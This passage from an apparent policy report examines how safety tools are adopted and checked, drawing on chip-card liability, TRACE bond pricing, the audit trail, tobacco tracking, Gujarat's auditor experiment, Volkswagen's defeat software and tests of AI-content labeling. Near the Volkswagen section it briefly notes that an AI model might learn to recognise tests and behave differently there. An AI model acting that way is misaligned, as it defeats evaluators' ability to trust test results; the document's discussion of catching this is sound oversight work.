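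Now take an electronics shop, again with invented numbers. It has in-person card sales *V* of $5 million a year, and a share *f* of 0.1%, or $5,000, is counterfeit fraud. Chip terminals would cost it *K*, $8,000, and last *N*, five years. Under the old rules they save the shop nothing. Under the new rules the shop pays for the share *s* of the fraud that involves accounts whose banks have issued chip cards, so it should buy the terminals if

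*s* × *f* × *V* × *N* > *K*.

When *s* is one-fifth, the terminals save the shop $5,000 over their life, and it is better off waiting. When *s* is four-fifths, they save $20,000, and the shop should buy them. Each bank that issues chip cards therefore gives shops more reason to install terminals.

A café with $300,000 in card sales and a fraud rate of 0.01% would save only $24 a year by switching to a chip terminal, so it might sensibly keep its old one. A law requiring chip terminals everywhere would have made the café switch anyway. Cooper and Zywicki see this as a strength of the liability shift, since each business knows its own costs and risks better than a regulator does.

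The shift left many small and medium-sized shops liable for fraud even after they had bought the equipment, because terminals needed certification before they could process chip payments and certification was delayed. From July 2016, Visa stopped banks from passing counterfeit losses of less than $25 on to shops.

Two Florida retailers also sued the four main networks, arguing that they had broken antitrust law by adopting nearly identical rules in the same month. The networks agreed to pay $231.7 million in all, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. Nilson Report's *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard* notes that Visa and Mastercard admitted no wrongdoing and that the court had concluded the retailers offered no direct evidence of collusion. AI developers that privately agreed on a common liability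 rule could expect a similar suit.

### What happened to fraud

Less than 5% of in-person credit card payments used chips in 2015, but nearly 90% did in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to accept chips and by 62% across all merchants.

The Kansas City Fed's figures for debit cards are much less encouraging. They separate networks such as Visa and Mastercard, where customers traditionally signed, from smaller networks where customers traditionally entered a PIN.

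| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit card sales | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then rose again. Visa's figures end in 2019, which may explain part of the disagreement. A likely cause of the later rise is the magnetic stripe, which American chip cards still carry. Criminals copy the stripe with devices attached to cash machines and fuel pumps, then put the copy on a card with a deliberately damaged chip so that the shop's terminal reads the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud cost only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

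Fraud might have been worse without the chips, since it was rising before 2015. Almost every shop faced the new rules on the same day, so there is no good comparison group. Gas stations come closest because they had a later deadline. Hayashi and colleagues found that the share of gas stations' in-person sales that banks charged back to them as fraud also rose, probably because criminals were exploiting the magnetic stripe while they still could.

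Some fraud seems to have moved online, where a chip doesn't help. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion and remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. But online shopping was growing anyway. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found that fraud per $100 of online debit sales on the signature networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. The chips therefore can't explain much of the trend. One reason may be that criminals could still commit fraud in shops fairly easily.

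The banks' share of debit card fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, largely because of the growth in online sales, and the cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%. Total losses more than doubled, from 7.8 to 17.6 cents per $100.

### Why American chip cards came without PINs

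A chip makes a card hard to copy, but a thief can still use a stolen card unless it also requires a PIN. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together. Most American banks asked for a signature instead, which the card networks stopped requiring in 2018. Walmart sued Visa in 2016 for the right to require PINs on debit cards. Banks had argued that shoppers wouldn't want to remember another number, and Walmart answered that shoppers already used a PIN at cash machines (Wahba, 2016, *Walmart Slaps Visa With Lawsuit Over Chip Cards*).

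Both companies also had fees at stake. Money cited a report that Walmart paid Visa about five cents more for each signature payment than for each PIN payment. On a $40 purchase, that difference is 12.5 cents per $100, almost eight times what lost and stolen cards cost on the signature networks in 2015. So Walmart had good reason to want PINs even if they prevented no fraud, and Visa had good reason to resist them.

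PINs seem to prevent fraud. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015 fraud amounted to about 4 cents per $100 of in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and about 13 cents per $100 of in-person payments without one. Cooper and Zywicki thought a PIN requirement would be wasteful because they reasonably expected payment by phone to make it obsolete soon. But fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on the signature networks over the next six years.

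Visa's liability shift covered only counterfeit cards, so it gave nobody a new reason to add a PIN. Anyone designing a similar rule for AI should expect firms to adopt the safeguard it specifies and ignore the others.

### TRACE: publishing the price of corporate bonds

Before 2002, investors could look up the latest price of a share but usually not of a corporate bond, because dealers traded bonds privately. Suppose a dealer buys a bond from a pension fund for $98 and sells it to an insurer for $100. The dealer keeps $2, and neither customer knows the other's price. If both could see that the bond had recently traded at $99, the fund would ask for more and the insurer would offer less.

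In July 2002, bond dealers had to start reporting their trades to a system called TRACE, which published prices and volumes. Dealers warned that this would make trading harder. They said a dealer who buys a large block needs time to resell it, and buyers who could see what the dealer paid would offer less. Dealers would then hold fewer bonds, and investors would struggle to sell quickly.

Dealers had to report trades in all publicly issued corporate bonds from the start. The regulator published the prices in four phases over three and a half years, as NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets* describes, so researchers could compare bonds whose prices were public with those whose prices were not yet published.

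*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) estimated that trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds in TRACE and by 20% for bonds outside it. A dealer probably finds it harder to overcharge for one bond when similar bonds have public prices. If so, a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the benefit, because TRACE also helped investors in the bonds it left out. According to *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (Schwert, 2021), Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007) also found that trading costs fell.

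The dealers' warning was partly right. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2019), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, found that trading costs fell for every type of bond but trading did not increase. In high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, costs fell 22.9% and trading fell 71.1%. The drop in trading harms investors if they can no longer sell when they need cash, but not if dealers merely stopped trading bonds among themselves. Asquith and colleagues estimated the total saving in trading costs at $600 million a year.

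Schwert also found that once trades in a bond were public, its price became a worse guide to whether the company would default within two years. Investors may do less research if others can watch and copy their trades.

Pay and employment fell at bond dealers, as one would expect, and some of the dealers' trading moved into bank loans and credit default swaps, according to Bessembinder and Maxwell's *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*.

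### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In May 2010 a "flash crash" briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Regulators then struggled to piece together what had happened from many separate records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database to record every order, quote and trade in US shares and options. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020.

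By 2025 the database cost more than $250 million a year. Under a 2023 SEC order, exchanges could pass their share of the bill on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association challenged the order in court. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down as "arbitrary and capricious", the same ground on which the repeal of the airbag rule had failed. The judges noted that financial firms could end up paying the entire cost (ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025)), and they thought the SEC had relied on an outdated analysis (Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*). The court left the database running (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)).

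Other opponents object to the surveillance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the audit trail one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance, and the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) says that Congress never authorized it. The privacy objection is sound, since a database that links millions of people to their investments would be a very attractive target for hackers. In 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, which reduces that risk.

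The SEC has since been looking for a cheaper arrangement. Under a two-year interim plan, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on a trade (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). In August 2026 the agency was considering direct control of the database (Doherty 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*). In November it proposed new governance and funding. Newsroom America reports that the proposal would rescind Rule 613, the 2012 order. The SEC and the industry still haven't settled who should own the audit trail or pay for it.

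TRACE had several advantages over the audit trail. Investors could use its prices at once and saved money on their trades, so the rule created a group with reason to defend it. Only regulators can use the audit trail, and its public benefit, better policing of markets, is hard to see. TRACE recorded only completed trades, a much smaller task than recording every order and quote, and it did not publish customers' identities. It also began by publishing a limited set of prices, so researchers could measure the results. The audit trail's builders introduced it in stages too, but the industry had to pay for those stages, and they produced nothing that an ordinary investor could notice.

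The exchanges had little reason to keep costs down if they could pass them on. They may have let costs grow for that reason, but the project's great size could also explain the growth. The case still suggests that whoever builds a safety tool should pay part of its cost without being able to pass that part on.

### Who pays when AI fails

Lawsuits have started to put the cost of AI failures on developers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's case against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead. Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, so the company could be liable for a defective design. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine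 sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November.

OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chats that November. The timing suggests that liability affects developers' behavior, although both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press.

Some legislators have made such suits easier to win. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify how a developer and a business customer should divide the damages. A revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product for which the maker is liable without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But the European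 Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and the Illinois audit law creates no new civil liability.

Many insurers are moving the cost back to the businesses that use AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The *Financial Times* had reported two months earlier that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley wanted regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. A business without cover has more reason to be careful, but a blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless businesses alike, so it doesn't reward any particular safety tool.

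Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because thousands of their customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all the businesses use one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. The average is still $100 million, but $10 billion in claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

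A few specialists do link their cover to testing. Armilla, which sells insurance through the Lloyd's market in London, assesses a model and pays for losses if the model's performance later drops below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. These policies give companies a reason to test whether a product works reliably.

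No public evidence shows that any insurer charges customers less for using location verification, watermarking or an interpretability audit. If an audit cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%, it would justify a discount of $100,000 a year. But an insurer needs claims data to know that the chance has fallen, and State Farm had the same difficulty with airbags.

### What a liability shift for AI would have to measure

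The liability shift for cards worked as an incentive because banks could pass on a loss without going to court, based on a few facts: how much money was missing, whether the bank had issued a chip card, and whether the shop's terminal could read it. An AI version would need similar records of what failed, who was responsible, and whether they had adopted the tool.

Location verification could supply most of what is needed to hold sellers liable for smuggled chips. If investigators find a smuggled chip, its serial number can identify the first buyer, and the verification server's log shows whether the chip was passing its location checks. But the harm is to national security and has no market price, so lawmakers would have to set a penalty. If a seller earns an extra $10,000 a chip by ignoring the risk of smuggling, and investigators find one smuggled chip in 20, the penalty would have to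 exceed $200,000 a chip to deter the seller. If location checks exposed half of all smuggled chips, a penalty of just over $20,000 would be enough.

Watermarking has a worse problem, which is that without a mark it is hard to tell whose model produced a faked recording, so a victim may not know which developer to sue for failing to mark it. The developers that did mark their output would be the easiest to identify and sue, which would give them a reason to stop marking it. A liability rule might work better for a large online platform that removes or ignores a mark, since the original file and the platform's copy would show what happened.

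Lawmakers could reduce the damages a developer owes if it had passed an audit. This would help the public only if developers that pass cause less harm than those that fail, and nobody has enough data to know whether they do. Until somebody does, a developer would have good reason to buy the easiest audit that qualified.

TRACE offers a model for collecting such data. Regulators could require every large AI developer to report safety incidents from the same date, then publish the reports in stages and see whether incidents become rarer where the public can read about them. Researchers studying TRACE could compare large groups because there were thousands of bonds, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so regulators would do better to publish one type of incident at a time across all the companies, perhaps starting with cybersecurity. Even then, they would have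 to check that companies weren't just reporting fewer incidents once the public could read the reports.

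## Checking that the adopted tool does its job

Like incident reports, a tool's presence can be misleading evidence of success. Nominal adoption, where the tool is present but doesn't do the job people adopted it for, is easy to mistake for success because everyone can see that the tool is there.

An opponent that can't stop a tool may adopt it in name only. It can supply a weaker version, as carmakers planned when they chose detachable belts over airbags. It can also keep control of the tool's data or choose who examines the tool. But a tool can fail without sabotage, even when its adopters want it to work, as the states that copied New York's cigarette test did. Reviewers should therefore check what the tool does before asking about anyone's motives.

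### A checklist

| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| How much the tool covers | The company says how many items it covers but not how many exist, or the gaps are where most of the harm happens |
| Who holds the data and keys | The regulator has to ask the company for records that the company could have changed |
| Who picks and pays the examiner | Examiners who report problems lose clients, or they charge less than a real examination would cost |
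| Whether the test resembles real use | The company knows when a test is happening, or results get worse when outsiders test without warning |
| What follows a bad result | Examiners have reported problems, but nobody has paid a fine, lost a license or fixed anything |

All five are worth checking because their weaknesses multiply. Suppose an audit rule covers 60% of violations, auditors honestly report half of those, and the regulator acts on 40% of the reports. Only 12% of violations then have any consequence. Making every auditor honest would raise that to 24%.

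### Codentify

A tobacco company earns money when it sells cigarettes to a distributor, even if smugglers later sell them untaxed. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites an estimate that a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illegal market in the 1990s. Company documents showed that the largest makers were involved. In 2004 Philip Morris International settled a smuggling case with the EU and agreed to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years. Three months later it applied for a patent on a pack-marking system it named Codentify.

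Codentify printed two codes on each pack at the factory. One recorded details such as the production line and the time. The other had 12 characters, which the system generated by encrypting a digital signature of the first code. An inspector could check the codes to see whether a pack was genuine.

An investigator could use Codentify's codes to find out where and when a company had made a smuggled pack, but not which distributor had bought it or where it had left the legal trade. Codentify did not store the codes, build a database or record a pack's journey, according to Sundiata Post. It also had no physical security feature, such as a hologram, so a counterfeiter could have copied a valid code from a real pack onto thousands of fakes. The industry told Reuters that Codentify did only part of the job and that critics were ignoring the other technology that companies used with it. This is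 a fair answer to the complaint about missing functions, but not to the complaint about who would control the system.

In 2010 Philip Morris licensed its Codentify system free of charge to its three main competitors. Leaked documents suggest it did so because the companies feared that governments would instead buy high-security tax stamps from outside suppliers, which would cost more and which the companies would not control. The companies set up a Swiss association that promised "Full Government control" in its brochure and did not mention there that the industry had developed the system.

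In Kenya in 2012, British American Tobacco used a Danish firm, FractureCode, to promote Codentify for the government's tracking contract instead of bidding itself. It bought the tender documents on FractureCode's behalf and drafted a letter of protest for the firm to send. Kenya chose the stamp maker SICPA anyway. According to government figures, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% from 2013 to 2015, and tobacco tax revenue rose by 20%. The timing suggests that the stamps worked, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

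Gilmore and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies' genuine products still made up about 60% to 70% of the illegal market, even though the industry said it used Codentify in more than 100 countries. A working tracking system should have shown where those packs left the legal supply chain. Their presence in the illegal market doesn't prove that the companies were helping smugglers, since a distributor can resell cigarettes without the maker's knowledge.

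### What the independence rules achieved

The World Health Organization's 2012 protocol on illicit tobacco requires each country that joins to set up a tracking system under its own control. The country's duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* reports that Codentify did not meet the requirement for government control.

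The industry's association then sold Codentify in June 2016 to Inexto, a company only a few weeks old, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director had worked for Philip Morris for 14 years and was one of Codentify's inventors. Philip Morris called Inexto fully independent. But Gallagher, Gilmore and Eads, in *Tracking and tracing the tobacco industry*, cite minutes from late 2017 showing that Inexto was still meeting monthly with senior managers from all four tobacco companies. At one meeting they discussed how Inexto could achieve "revenue independence", less than a month after the European Commission published draft rules on that subject.

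The EU started its own tracking system in May 2019. *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* describes how the system records every pack from the maker to the last firm before the shop, so it covers far more of a pack's journey than Codentify did. The Commission also blocked a proposal, which Inexto had worked on, to let manufacturers generate their own codes. Organizations appointed by each member state now generate the codes.

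The EU was less strict about storage and auditing. Manufacturers choose and pay the companies that store the data, and they propose and pay the auditors who check them, but the Commission must approve both. To count as independent at the start, a company had to get less than 10% of its worldwide sales from the tobacco sector, so one with €10 billion in sales could earn almost €1 billion from tobacco firms and still qualify. In later years the limit is 20%.

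Gallagher and colleagues found that seven of the eight storage providers the Commission approved had earlier business links with tobacco companies. Some links were weak. For example, one provider's parent had Philip Morris as a client in the 1990s and early 2000s. Others were close, since four of the seven were subsidiaries of Atos, which had helped develop Codentify. In a statement carried by Tobacco Reporter (2024), the Commission maintains that it and the member states "exercise full control over this system". It has a good point about the codes and officials' real-time access to the data, but it doesn't explain in the statement why manufacturers should choose the auditors.

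Joossens and Roman, who work for an anti-smoking group, complained in *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (2025) that by late 2025 the EU had required up to 200 billion codes on tobacco products, but there was still no official report on whether the system worked. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* followed in April 2026. It found "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade", according to Ward's *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, an article from a trade body for tax stamp makers. The Commission concluded that the system had probably helped to keep illegal trade falling. But the trade was already falling before 2019, and the slope would also be unchanged if the system had done nothing. The slope itself is uncertain, because the Commission lacks comprehensive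 data on the size of the illegal market, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026).

Counterfeits may explain part of the disappointing result. A study by the accounting firm KPMG for Philip Morris estimated that consumption of counterfeit cigarettes in the EU rose from 15.3 billion to 18.3 billion in a year, while consumption of other illegal cigarettes stayed at about 23 billion. Counterfeiters never register their packs, so a system that tracks legal packs can't track theirs. The industry has an interest in blaming counterfeiters, but if its figures are roughly right, even a system fully independent of the industry would miss over 40% of the illegal cigarettes smoked in the EU.

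### Paying auditors to tell the truth

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on who should pick and pay an examiner. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

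Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
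- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A one-in-five chance of a back-check per plant makes it likely that an auditor who falsifies many reports will have at least one checked. If an auditor falsified reports on ten plants and each had an independent 20% chance of a check, the chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

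Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution slightly below the legal limit. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one. This suggests that the old system had corrupted ordinary auditors and that the state didn't need to find more honest ones.

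The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the cut at 28%. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

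The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, so random assignment alone might have achieved much less. J-PAL reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice over assignments.

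For honest audits to work, the regulator must also use them. Manufacturers had asked a court to abolish Gujarat's audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on the reports (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016). In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to follow them up. The regulator had been willing to punish polluters. About one in ten plants in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before it began. But the regulator had little reason to act on audits it believed were false.

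### Volkswagen's defeat software

In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers and runs through a set pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen equipped its diesel cars with software that used clues like these to detect a test and switch on the full pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

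Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could comply on the road.

A test has to be repeatable, but one that never changes is easy to recognize. A regulator can keep a fixed test for deciding who passes and add surprise tests in normal use to check whether the fixed test still predicts behavior there. Gujarat's auditors had a milder form of this problem, because plants knew when they were coming and could run their filters that day. The back-checkers came unannounced. An AI model might learn to tell a test from ordinary use even if nobody intends it to, so auditors should compare its test results with records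 of its behavior with customers.

### Do platforms label AI-made content?

A reader sees a label on an AI-made picture only if four steps all work: the developer's tool adds a mark, the file keeps it, the platform recognizes it, and the platform shows a label. If each step works 90% of the time, only about 66% of pictures end up with a label, even though every company involved could report a 90% success rate.

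In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether five platforms were labeling AI-made images and videos as they had promised. It published 516 posts with such content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. The Washington Post ran a smaller test with one video from OpenAI's Sora that carried signed metadata. Of eight platforms, only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and its notice was easy to miss.

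Indicator repeated its test the following spring with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labeling 67%, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from a news industry standards body, explains that Meta's AI tool added a note in one metadata format. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check for that format. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the rival C2PA format, yet Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to content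 from meta.ai.

These tests used a few tools and a few hundred files, so the exact percentages may not hold for other content. They also came before the marking rules in California and the EU took effect in August 2026, so they measured what companies did voluntarily. That August, Indicator looked for tools that detect AI-made content from 13 companies. It found tools for only six, and it fooled all but one of them.

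### The AI tools in December 2026

| | Location verification | Provenance watermarking | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Over 100,000 of the millions of GPUs Nvidia has sold | Major developers mark their output, but users of downloadable models can avoid it | Six companies under the White House accord; the largest developers in Illinois from 2028 |
| **Data and keys** | Nvidia supplies the software, and records feed into government audits | Each developer holds its own keys | The developer holds the evidence, and Illinois will get a redacted report |
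| **Examiner** | No published outside test | No independent body checks developers' claims | The developer picks and pays |
| **Realistic test** | Nobody has published results from surprise moves or faked replies | Journalists' tests are realistic, but no regulator runs them routinely | Mostly a check of whether a company followed its own plan |
| **Bad result** | The government could refuse export licenses, but has no set penalty for a failed check | The marking duties are too new to judge enforcement | Fines in Illinois from 2028; no penalty under the accord |

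Fleet Intelligence, like Codentify, comes from a company whose products smugglers want. But Nvidia has published the software's code, and no public evidence against the company is comparable to the documents that tied tobacco companies to smuggling. The Commerce Department could remove much of the remaining doubt by running the verification servers itself or hiring someone to run them, because it would then have its own record of every check.

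Labeling would be the easiest of the three to check. One journalist produced Indicator's second set of results in a few weeks, so a regulator could post a thousand marked files every month and publish the share that each platform labels. The regulator would have to use ordinary accounts and vary the files, or platforms could learn to recognize the test.

Illinois could copy Gujarat's audit reforms before its own audits begin in 2028. It could charge developers a fixed fee, pay auditors from a central fund and assign them at random from an approved list. With so few developers and qualified auditors, some random matches would create conflicts of interest, and the state would have to redraw them. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random fifth of each audit. These back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. A second AI auditor could likewise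 confirm whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether the model is honest.
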